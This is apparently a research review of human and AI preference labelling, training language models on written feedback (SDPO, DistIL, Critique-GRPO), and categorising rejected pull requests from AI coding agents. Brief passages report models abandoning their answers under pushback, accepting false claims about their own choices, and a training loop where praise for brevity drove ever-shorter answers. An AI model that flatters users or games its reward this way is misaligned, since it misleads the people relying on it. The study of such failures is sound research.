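The same is true of flattery, where an answer pleases people by agreeing with them. A person who believes that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July will rate B as accurate. A yes-or-no label doesn't show the cause of this error, but the comment "B is right about July" does. Replacing people with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu asked models to choose between two answers, then told them the other one was much better and they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching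 was 91%.

HelpSteer2's annotators favoured the second answer in both their graded preferences and their separate helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues report that annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and rated the second more helpful in 39.3% and the first in 33.9%. With about 9,100 pairs, the difference is too large to be chance. The second answers may have come from stronger models more often, or people may remember the last thing they read more favourably. Showing each pair in both orders to different annotators would distinguish these explanations, and it works equally well with any kind of label.

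Structure can create a bias of its own. In the halo effect, an overall impression colours the ratings on every criterion. Suppose each rating has a random error with a variance of 1, plus a halo error with a variance of 1 that is the same for all the criteria. The average of *K* ratings then has an error variance of

$$1 + \frac{1}{K}$$

For one rating this is 2, and for five it is 1.2, so five ratings work like 1.7 independent ones. Even a hundred would work like fewer than two. Worse, a developer may mistake five high ratings for five separate pieces of evidence. Quan's experiment didn't test for a halo, and high agreement can't rule one out, since annotators may share the same overall impression. Giving each criterion to a different annotator would prevent one person's impression from spreading, but each annotator would have to read the answers.

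### Ratings that contradict choices

People's ratings of answers often disagree with their direct comparisons of the same answers, though both should lead to the same winner if people had stable opinions. Bansal and colleagues collected both for answers from a small language model, using a scale from 1 to 7 for the ratings and allowing "equal" in the comparisons. The two formats gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. They also disagreed in 59% of the 42,000 comparisons that GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled in both ways.

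The two formats disagreed 58% of the time, which is high, given that they would differ 67% of the time if they were unrelated and the three possible results were equally common. But the 58% includes cases where one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and ties are common on a seven-point scale when people give many answers the top mark, as they did here. People also disagree with each other when they use the same format, so unless the same person gave both labels, some of the 58% is ordinary disagreement. The answers with inconsistent labels were closer in perceived quality than those with consistent labels.

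When the researchers read individual cases, they found people who gave a dense answer a higher rating but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison. This makes sense for the summer question, because B looks thorough on its own, but a reader who compares it with A, which has no claim about July, has a reason to check B's.

In HelpSteer2, by contrast, rating differences closely matched graded preferences, probably in part because Wang and colleagues averaged and filtered the labels. Their annotators also rated both answers just before choosing between them, so they may have tried to make their choices match their ratings. Collecting ratings and preferences in one sitting may therefore make labels look more reliable than they are.

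The evaluation format also affected which training method seemed to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved on the original language model by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the results, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who uses the same format for training and evaluation may mistake an effect of the format for better answers.

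### Error and disagreement

Two people can give different labels because one made a mistake or because they want different things. Asking the same person twice helps tell these apart. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a study that repeated five questions and measured how often annotators agreed with their own earlier answers, separately from how often they agreed with each other.

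Suppose people repeat their own choice with probability *a* and match another person's with probability *b*. If everyone has a stable preference for each pair and makes independent slips at the same rate, the share of cases in which two people truly want the same answer is

$$s = \frac{a + b - 1}{2a - 1}$$

If *a* is 80% and *b* is 65%, then *s* is 75%. This means people slip about 11% of the time and really disagree in a quarter of cases. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, *b* would also be 80%. Five repeated questions are too few for a precise estimate, and people who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. The formula also counts an error that everyone makes every time as a shared preference.

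*AttuneBench* attributes its annotators' low agreement on choices to real differences in preference. The two annotators who agreed least, with a κ of −0.02, also differed most in age, sex and mental health history. With only three annotators, this could easily be a coincidence. Broader evidence comes from M. J. Zhang and colleagues' *Diverging Preferences* (2025), which Wu cites for the finding that more than 30% of examples had disagreements with systematic causes.

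Detailed labels are most useful here when two people pick different answers, because yes-or-no labels record the disagreement but not the reason for it. If both people rate answer B as inaccurate and friendly, but only one prefers it, they weigh those qualities differently, and a third vote won't reveal a correct answer. If they disagree about whether B is accurate, a developer can check the facts.

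### Whether people know their own reasons

Asking people to write their reasons or pick them from a list assumes that they can tell why they made a choice. Psychologists have doubted this since at least 1977, when Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment with four identical pairs of stockings. According to Wu, people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and they cited differences in quality that did not exist.

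In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Wu tested whether people would report that their preference labels had been swapped. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, they saw one answer on a new page, labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

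One participant compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and picked the one that connected the name with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Not all the justifications were invented. Some described the answer the person had actually chosen, and others were too vague to match to either answer. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some who described them afterwards had not objected at the time. The page showed no letter and no second answer, so some people may have noticed something odd and assumed they had clicked the wrong button. Many may have had a weak preference, since their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time.

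The experiment is good evidence that a fluent reason doesn't prove that the annotator chose carefully. It is weaker evidence that ordinary reasons are false, because real labelling tools don't swap the answers. Annotators who can still see both answers, or who write their reasons before choosing, have less need to reconstruct their thinking. Wu's study tested neither approach, so it is unclear how much either helps.

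Some language models detected false claims about their own choices more often when they could see their written reasoning. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had not chosen. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this claim 1.5% of the time when it could see the reasoning it had given for its choice, and 52% of the time when it could see only the choice. Three other models were also clearly worse at detecting the false claim without their reasoning, while six detected it nearly every time with or without it.

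A person's stated reason for preferring an answer can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. Someone may pick answer A because it is short, then notice a factual error in answer B when asked to explain. Citing the error misstates why they chose A, but it describes B correctly, so a reward model can learn from it. Reasons that describe only an impression, such as "A felt more natural", can't be checked against the answers in this way. To test whether the error decided the choice, a developer could delete the sentence containing it from B and ask other people to compare the answers again. If just as many still preferred A, the error had not mattered to them.

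## Training a model directly on written feedback

A comment that corrects the July sentence in answer B may make a reward model more accurate, but the proposing model receives only a score, and a dull style or a missing fact could have produced the same score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a correct but repetitive answer and a compact but typo-filled one, which might both score 0.8.

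Several newer methods show the written feedback to the model that generates the answers during training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, ranks such methods by how much of the feedback they keep, from those that train on the full text to those that reduce it to one number. All of them face the difficulty that someone who asks why summer is warm has no feedback to supply, so the model has to learn from feedback in training how to give better first answers without it.

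Training on written feedback is usually compared with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses only the outcome score. GRPO gives every word of an answer the same push, up or down, depending on how the answer's score compares with its group's average. Training reasoning reward models on verdicts does the same. If answer B failed, its correct paragraphs would become less likely along with the July sentence. If every answer in the group failed, the model would learn nothing from them.

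### Re-scoring an answer with the feedback in view

In January 2026, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). It has four steps:

- The model answers a prompt.
- A program, another model or a person gives feedback on the answer, such as an error message.
- The same model goes through its answer again with the feedback added to its input. It writes nothing new, but calculates how likely each possible next word now is at every position.
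- Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with the feedback.

The model without the feedback is called the student, and the model with it the self-teacher. The loss adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions at each position *t*:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid \text{prompt, earlier words}) \;\|\; P(\cdot \mid \text{prompt, feedback, earlier words})\big)$$

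Training treats the self-teacher's predictions as fixed, because otherwise it could lower the loss by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

Suppose the model wrote "the Earth is closest to the Sun in July", and the feedback is "The Earth is farthest from the Sun in July." With invented probabilities, the re-scoring might look like this:

| Possible next word | Without feedback | With feedback | Logarithm of the ratio |
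|---|---|---|---|
| "Earth", after "the" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "closest", after "the Earth is" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| "farthest", in the same place | 0.30 | 0.95 | +1.2 |
| "July", after "closest to the Sun in" | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.6 |
| "January", in the same place | 0.45 | 0.88 | +0.7 |

The word-by-word adjustments in the last column replace GRPO's single adjustment. Training makes "closest" and "July" less likely and leaves the probability of "Earth" unchanged. It also raises the probability of two words that the model didn't write, either of which would have made the sentence true. The paragraph about the torch beam hardly changes, because the feedback doesn't make its words any less likely.

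Hübotter and colleagues give a real example from the open model Qwen3-8B. When asked for a program that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, the model wrote a correct one. It then received the feedback "Don't include n." Although this feedback contained no corrected code, it changed the model's token probabilities mainly where the program sets the end of the range.

The self-teacher has to change more slowly than the student. When both changed together, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy on a programming test was 36%, compared with 49% to 51% for slowly changing self-teachers. Replacing the divergence in the formula with a symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also made training more stable.

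### Error messages against a pass-or-fail score

The main test used 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. When a program failed, the feedback included the error or the failed test. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts.

Unlike GRPO, SDPO uses text and corrects individual words. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's corrections so that each answer received a single number, as it does in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both differences helped.

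Besides the error messages, the self-teacher also received another attempt at the same problem if one had succeeded. A shorter training run compared these types of feedback.

| What the self-teacher saw | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error message | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own successful answers | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt being re-scored | 44.5% |

Using error messages alone worked about as well as GRPO's pass-or-fail score. The large gain came from combining them with a successful answer, which requires a pass-or-fail check to find. Written feedback added nearly six points over the pass-or-fail check alone, but the check was still needed. Showing the self-teacher the original attempt made results worse, because the self-teacher then tended to repeat that attempt.

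A test on harder problems gives cleaner evidence that the text itself helps. The researchers picked nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves and trained the model on one problem at a time. Until the first success, every attempt has the same score, so GRPO can't learn. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53% of cases. Sampling repeatedly from the untrained model succeeded in 42% of cases, and keeping the error messages in one long conversation succeeded in 36%. The sample is small and leaves out problems that none of the methods solved.

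SDPO also depends on how well a model can use feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was large for the bigger Qwen3 models and slight for the smallest, and it did worse than GRPO with an older 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Feedback that follows the answer

A correct answer is not always the best feedback. If the self-teacher re-scored answer B with answer A's two dry sentences in its context, it would assign a lower probability to B's friendly wording throughout, including where B is right.

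Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found this effect in mathematics. They used self-distillation to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique from a larger model that had seen both the reference solution and the small model's attempt. Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and they reported each method's best result at any point in training, so the gap between the two kinds of feedback could be due to chance.

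The changes in the probability of individual words are more convincing. In the paper's examples, the reference solution made nearly every word of a correct attempt less likely, while the critique made the words around a mistake less likely and the rest more likely. But this worked only if the critique repeated the correct steps word for word. When it only labeled a step as correct, the words of that step became less likely. Human feedback such as "the first paragraph is fine" could likewise make the words of that paragraph less likely.

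*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem. When a separate model reads the feedback and acts as the teacher, the student can pick up habits of the teacher that have nothing to do with the feedback. The paper's remedy is to compare the teacher's predictions before and after it reads the feedback, and train the student on the difference.

### Other ways to use the text

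SDPO uses a comment to re-score words that the model has already written. Three other methods use it differently.

| Method | What the comment does | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Training on revisions | Helps the model write a second answer | The second answer, as a reply to the original prompt |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Describes the answer in the model's input | The original answer, good or bad |
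| Critique-GRPO | Helps the model revise when every first attempt fails | First attempts and revisions, with scores for both |

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, developed the first of these. The model answers, reads a critique and writes a revision. Training then makes the revision more or less likely as a first answer, with the weight

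$$\text{weight} = \text{score of the revision} - \text{average score of the first attempts}$$

Suppose one of four first attempts is right and all four revisions are right. Subtracting the first attempts' average score of 0.25 from each revision's score of 1 gives each revision a weight of 0.75. GRPO would instead subtract the revisions' own average, which is 1, giving each a weight of zero, so the model would learn nothing in the cases where the critiques worked best.

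The researchers also trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary training on scores. They tested the model's first answers, which it gave without feedback.

| Task | GRPO | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
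| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (LitBench, out of 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Other writing (WritingBench, out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The gains were largest on puzzles, where the training and test problems were similar. Replacing each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct made training on revisions less effective, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critiques came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, about thirty times the size of the model being trained, so some of the gain may have come from the larger model's knowledge. Training the smaller model on the larger model's answers would have shown how much.

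The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues needs no revision. It learns to produce an answer from a prompt together with the comment that the answer received. For answer B, the input would be the summer question plus "easy to follow, but wrong about July", and the output would be B. A user later puts the desired comment in the input, such as "accurate and easy to follow". By Bayes' rule, the ideal result is

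$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, comment}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{start}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{comment} \mid \text{prompt, answer})$$

The trained model keeps the starting model's answer probabilities, except that it gives answers likely to earn the comment in its input more often. Bad answers are also useful for training, because the model learns from them what a bad comment means. On MATH500, the trained model got 68.5% right when its input contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism.

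Training on a fixed set of comments raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from imitating correct answers. In a second stage, the model generated new answers with praise in its input and was trained on fresh comments about them. Accuracy rose to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, which trains on scores. These similar results suggest that text can replace the score, but not that it is better. The result also depended on the training settings, and the researchers' default settings gave only 35.3%. The researchers still used scores to select the comments that counted as praise.

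When the requested praise included "concise", the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and then wrote even shorter ones. Leaving out comments about length stopped this.

Critique-GRPO combines written feedback with numerical scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, started with a model that GRPO could no longer improve. It still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. When the model was told only that an answer was wrong, it corrected itself on 7% of those questions, and also giving it the correct final answer didn't help. With a step-by-step critique, it corrected itself on 55%. This result agrees with the theorem of Xu, Nie and colleagues that pointing out a faulty step can greatly shorten a search.

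The effect was much smaller after training. Critique-GRPO has the model revise its answers only when every first attempt at a question fails. It then adds the best revisions to the group of attempts and trains on all the scores together. It also gives extra weight to words in the revisions that the model would have been unlikely to write.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
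| Critique-GRPO, told only "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, told the right answer as well | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, with step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

These are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Nearly half of the gain came without any explanation of the mistake. When the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time for Qwen2.5-7B, revisions with critiques contributed 0.6 points, choosing the better revisions 0.7, and the extra weight on unlikely words 3.1. The extra weight works only on revisions, but its contribution shows how much the result depends on the training method as well as on the feedback. Qwen3-8B scored 68.1% with critiques it wrote of its own answers, almost as high as with critiques from an outside model.

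### Skipping the faulty steps

An AI agent that repairs software may take dozens of steps, such as opening files, editing them and running tests. In the standard method, rejection fine-tuning, developers train on successful attempts and discard the rest. But a failed attempt can contain many good steps, and on difficult tasks most attempts fail.

Step rejection fine-tuning, introduced in May 2026, trains on failed attempts as well. A critic model judges each step, and training keeps the faulty steps in the input but excludes them from the loss. The model therefore learns what to do after a mistake without learning to make it. For example, if an agent edits the wrong file and then undoes the change, the model learns from the undo step, with the wrong edit as context.

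Error messages can sometimes replace the critic. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a program that searches the terminal's output for errors and masks the step that caused each one. It ignores errors that appear when the agent reproduces a bug or runs a test, since those are a normal part of the work. The masking raised performance by over two points, although the training data consisted of high-quality attempts, not failed ones. This method can catch invalid commands but misses mistakes that produce no error message, such as a valid edit to the wrong file.

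Masking uses very little of the text from the critic or the terminal, because it reduces the feedback on each step to a yes-or-no label.

### When a better teacher lowers the reward

Self-distillation assumes that a model improves as it moves towards a better-performing self-teacher. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this assumption can fail, even with infinitesimally small training steps. Their example has three possible answers. The last two columns show how fast each answer's probability changes at the start of training, under SDPO's original loss and under the loss they propose.

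| Answer | Reward | Student | Self-teacher | Change under SDPO's loss | Change under the proposed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 5% | 30% | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | +0.52 | +0.15 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

The self-teacher has a higher average reward than the student. But the student gives the mediocre answer nine times as much probability as the self-teacher does, and SDPO's loss depends on the logarithm of that ratio, so training quickly removes probability from the mediocre answer. Most of it goes to the bad answer, which the student already favours, and the student's average reward falls. The Jensen–Shannon version also lowers the reward at first in this example.

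However, if the self-teacher stayed fixed and training continued in small steps, the average reward would drop to about 0.23 and then climb to the self-teacher's 0.325. The example therefore proves only that self-distillation need not improve a model at every step. The self-teacher also gives the bad answer a higher probability than the student does, so the proposed loss raises that probability too, but more slowly.

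Agrawal and colleagues' other objection is that SDPO doesn't account for delayed consequences, because it corrects each word as if the words before it were given. Suppose answer B's final paragraph opens with "The distance from the Sun matters too", which leads to the July mistake. SDPO makes that opening less likely only if the feedback changes the probability of the opening itself.

They use a two-step problem to prove that this can matter. The student and the self-teacher both start by choosing *a*, *b* or *c* equally often, and only *b* earns a reward. After *a*, the student can't fully match the self-teacher's next prediction. SDPO's update never changes how often the student makes each first choice, so the average reward stays at 1/3. An update that counts later mismatches makes the student choose *a* less often, which raises the average reward to 2/5. However, the example favours this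 second update. The self-teacher's own average reward is also 1/3, and if *a* had earned the reward instead of *b*, avoiding *a* would have lowered the student's average to 1/5.

Their remedy, DistIL, changes both parts. At each position, it uses the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_{w} P_{\text{teacher}}(w)\,\log P_{\text{student}}(w)$$

where *w* runs over the possible next words. With small enough steps, this moves the student's probabilities straight towards the self-teacher's, so the reward rises in proportion to the gap between them. DistIL also holds each word responsible for the average cross-entropy of the words that follow it.

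The guarantee of steady improvement assumes that the earlier words are fixed, so it doesn't cover the part of the method that deals with delayed consequences. It also assumes that the model can represent the required change. The tested version uses larger, approximate steps. DistIL may also discourage openings that leave many good ways to continue, because cross-entropy is high wherever the self-teacher is unsure of the next word, even if the student matches its predictions exactly. This could be a drawback in creative writing.

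The table gives average accuracy for each method. The mathematics figures average five tests.

| Task and feedback | Model | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, with the model's own successful answers | Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Programming, with error messages | Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| Hard mathematics, with worked solutions | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 55.8% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
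| | Qwen3-8B | 66.4% | 67.3% | 68.0% |

DistIL had the highest average in every row. In mathematics, GRPO left the models unchanged because they never solved a training problem and so never earned a reward. When the researchers trained on materials science without holding each word responsible for later words, accuracy was lower and less steady, which supports their second objection.

In programming, the only task with feedback on the model's mistakes, the advantage was only 1.5 points, or about two of the 131 problems. Hübotter and colleagues had reported 48.8% for SDPO with different test settings. In science and mathematics, the self-teacher saw correct solutions, so those results provide little evidence about learning from comments.

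DistIL can also learn from samples of a teacher's words, without knowing the probabilities the teacher assigned to them. In principle, the teacher could be a person who writes what should come next, so DistIL could learn from human corrections. Agrawal and colleagues did not try this.

### Feedback from programs, models and people

Programs or language models, rather than people, supplied the feedback in all of these experiments, including the comparisons with GRPO. Kara and Ersoy do cite two papers from 2026 that use self-distillation on feedback from users.

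Human comments are likely to be vaguer. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, imitate both a professional reviewer and an ordinary user. Training on the simulated user's comments gave 32.8% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 35.3% for the reviewer's. The loss is modest, but GPT-5-nano wrote both comments in the same reply, so the user's version may have been vaguer without being wrong more often.

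People also make mistakes that a program doesn't. An error message nearly always reports a real failure, whereas a user who shares B's mistake about July might "correct" an answer that was right. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) notes that standard self-distillation treats all feedback as infallible, and that a self-teacher can still be wrong after reading good feedback. According to the survey of verbal reinforcement learning, models may learn to follow critiques whether or not they are correct. Critique-GRPO and training on revisions limit the damage by checking outcomes, so a revision that follows bad advice earns no reward. SDPO lacks this check when it receives only the comment.

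Most of the tasks also had answers that a computer could check. The exception was creative writing, where language models judged the results. Hübotter and colleagues list open-ended writing without a reliable check as an open question for SDPO. Developers depend most on people's judgments for this kind of writing.

The greatest obstacle may be the cost of human feedback. A reward model learns from a fixed set of labels and can then score any number of new answers. SDPO needs feedback on the answers the model is currently writing, so people would have to keep commenting throughout training. Luo and colleagues' first stage avoids this by using a fixed set of comments, but it produced less than a fifth of their total gain. A developer could instead train a second model to imitate people's comments and use it to supply the feedback. The model being trained would then receive reasons instead of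 a score, but, as with a reward model, it would be learning from a model's estimate of what people would say.

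## Building a fixed list of rejection reasons

Picking a reason from a list takes much less effort than writing a comment, so people could keep doing it for as long as a model is training. This only helps if different people pick the same reason for the same fault, the list covers most rejections, and each reason calls for a different change in the proposal.

Much of the recent evidence comes from software projects, where AI coding agents propose changes, called pull requests, and the project's maintainers merge or close them. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sorted 562 rejected pull requests into 11 reasons. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) sorted 654 by reason, including about a sixth that were written by human programmers. In both studies, the researchers inferred the reasons afterwards from the discussions,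 rather than having maintainers choose from a list.

| Reason | Change it calls for |
|---|---|
| Duplicates existing work | Search for earlier contributions before starting |
| Fails the project's tests | Run the tests and fix the code before submitting |
| Too large to review | Split the contribution into parts |
| Wrong branch | Submit the same code to the right branch |
| Unwanted feature | Propose something else |
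| Closed without review | None that anyone can infer |

A category can look clear and still mix cases that call for different changes. For example, one of the duplicates Ehsani and colleagues cite is contribution 706 to a project, which the maintainers closed in favour of contribution 715. Contribution 715 was opened later, so the agent could not have found it by searching.

### From examples to categories

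Researchers usually build a list from examples. Kondo, Alfadel and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical study on declined proposals*, did this for 448 declined proposals to change the programming language Go:

- Two experienced programmers read randomly chosen proposals and independently named the reason for each, a method called open coding. They discussed and refined the categories until they agreed. They stopped when 50 proposals in a row had produced no new reason, which happened after 90, and then checked 10 more.
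- One of them and a newcomer to the study labelled batches of 20 proposals using the written guide. After each batch with too little agreement, they discussed the differences and revised the guide. The fourth round passed.
- The same two people then labelled all 448 proposals and settled their remaining differences by discussion.

The resulting list has nine reasons, from poor feasibility (23%) to licence problems (0.4%). The guide also has rules for separating reasons that overlap. For example, a proposal based on a misunderstanding of Go counts as *lack of knowledge*, but if the contributor overlooked an existing solution, it counts as *existing alternatives*.

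The stopping rule finds common reasons but can easily miss rare ones. A reason behind 5% of rejections has an 8% chance of not appearing in 50 proposals in a row, but one behind 1% has a 61% chance. Some rare faults, such as security holes, matter more than common ones, so a developer may need to add them to the list without waiting for an example.

Borrowing a list saves work, but a new kind of proposal can fail for reasons that aren't on it. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) started from 14 reasons in earlier research and found 12 of them among 219 rejected contributions. The researchers added two, for code style and for failed or missing tests. Nakashima and colleagues added four to a similar list, including one for experiments that nobody meant to merge.

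### Checking that people agree

Ehsani and colleagues used a shorter procedure. Two coders labelled 50 rejected contributions and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. They discussed every disagreement, revised the categories and added a group for agents that ignore instructions or licence rules. They then labelled another 50 and reached a kappa of 0.91.

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If both coders had used each reason as often as it occurs in the full sample, they would have agreed by chance on about 26% of contributions. Under that assumption, a kappa of 0.55 corresponds to about 67% agreement, and a kappa of 0.91 to about 93%.

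The second figure overstates agreement under the revised list because it covers all 100 contributions, including the 50 that the coders had already discussed. The coders must have changed some of their labels for those 50, because otherwise even perfect agreement on the other 50 would have given an overall kappa of only about 0.78. If they ended up agreeing on all of the first 50, kappa on the new contributions was about 0.82, which is still a large improvement. Only one coder labelled each of the remaining 500 contributions, so nobody measured whether the agreement lasted.

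Some lists produce lower agreement between labelers. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) had two people label 306 rejected bug fixes using a list of 14 reasons. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.605, and a third person settled 93 disagreements.

A single kappa can also hide categories with low agreement. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people sorted reasoning failures with a kappa of 0.906. Two language models that sorted 600 outputs agreed on 71% overall, but on only 8% for needless work after the right answer and 0% for an early error that spreads unnoticed. A developer should therefore measure agreement for each reason and redefine, merge or drop those with low agreement. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a list of agent failures that shrank from 18 candidates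 to 12 in this way.

Longer lists may be harder to apply. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agreement between two language models (measured by kappa) ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks and was lowest on the two with the most complex lists. The tasks differed in other ways too, so list length may not be the only cause.

The wording of the instructions can matter more than who applies them. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied a failure in which a model notices a necessary part of a mathematics problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers of 11 languages and the language model Claude Sonnet 5 agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (kappa = 0.93), but not on whether a wrong answer showed this failure (kappa = 0.09).

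A second set of native speakers agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.66 on the cases where both gave a definite answer. Beesetty then gave the same language model the instructions written for people, with their narrower definition and worked example. On 106 cases, its kappa with the second set of speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Both sets of speakers had seen the same example, though, so they may have agreed partly because they copied the same narrow reading.

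### Rejections without a reason

The larger problem in practice is that many rejections come with no reason at all.

| Study | Rejected proposals | Without a clear reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654 | 67.9% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49.3% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 40.6% (closed without meaningful review) |
| Kondo and colleagues | 448 | 0% |

The studies differ in what they count as a reason. For example, Nakashima and colleagues count inactivity as a reason, while Ehsani and colleagues include inactive contributions among those closed without review. Go's result probably reflects its formal process, in which maintainers discuss each proposal and announce a decision.

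If reasons go missing at random, the average information they provide per rejection falls in proportion to the share of rejections that include one. Eight equally common reasons provide 3 bits per rejection when people always give a reason. When 67.9% of rejections have none, the average falls to 0.96 bits. If people reject half of all proposals, reasons add about 0.5 bits per proposal to the verdict, compared with 1.5 if every rejection included one.

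In practice, some reasons are more common than others, which reduces the information they carry. Ehsani and colleagues' 11 reasons would carry 3.5 bits if they were equally common, but by their counts they carry 2.35. Of that, 0.97 bits only separate contributions that somebody reviewed from those that nobody did, which leaves 1.4 bits about what the reviewers objected to. Kondo and colleagues' nine reasons carry 2.9 bits, because no single reason dominates.

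Rejection reasons are unlikely to go missing at random, and the resulting bias is more harmful than the lost information. In Nakashima and colleagues' data, the share of rejected contributions without a reason was 49.5% for the agents Devin and Claude Code, 62.4% for human programmers and 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex. Reasons were also missing more often when a contribution was closed quickly or by its own author.

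Some reasons are also easier to record than others. Devin automatically closes its inactive contributions and posts a message saying so, so inactivity is nearly always recorded when it is the reason. It accounts for 32% of Devin's rejections but 64% of those with a known reason. A maintainer who dislikes a design has to type an explanation, while one who sees a failed test may not write anything because the failure is already on the page.

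Suppose half of all rejected contributions fail their tests and half have a poor design, and maintainers explain 20% of the first kind and 60% of the second. Poor design will make up 75% of the stated reasons, however many rejections a developer collects. Nakashima and colleagues suggest filtering out contributions that are likely to lack a reason, such as those that their authors closed within a week. This makes the data easier to study but leaves the bias in place. It would be better to require a reason for each rejection in a small random sample, which would show how much the volunteered reasons differ from those for rejections in general.

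A rejection without a reason also doesn't show whether the proposal was at fault. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejections after removing contributions that only bots had reviewed. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of cases. Another 31.2% had causes in the project's workflow, such as duplication or long inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Nearly half of the explained rejections therefore came from the workflow rather than a clear failure by the agent, but a yes-or-no label would have marked every rejection as a bad proposal.

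### When several reasons apply

Answer B to the summer question contains a factual error and may also be too long at four paragraphs. If a labeller can tick only one reason, their choice depends partly on which fault they notice first.

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, met this problem when they sorted the reasons why language models refuse requests. They wanted categories that covered every refusal and never overlapped, and concluded that this was impossible if each category was to remain an intuitive reason. A text-only model asked for an explicit image, for example, should refuse because of the content and also because it can't make images. They kept 16 categories, let annotators choose several, and left out *ethical considerations* because it overlapped with too many others.

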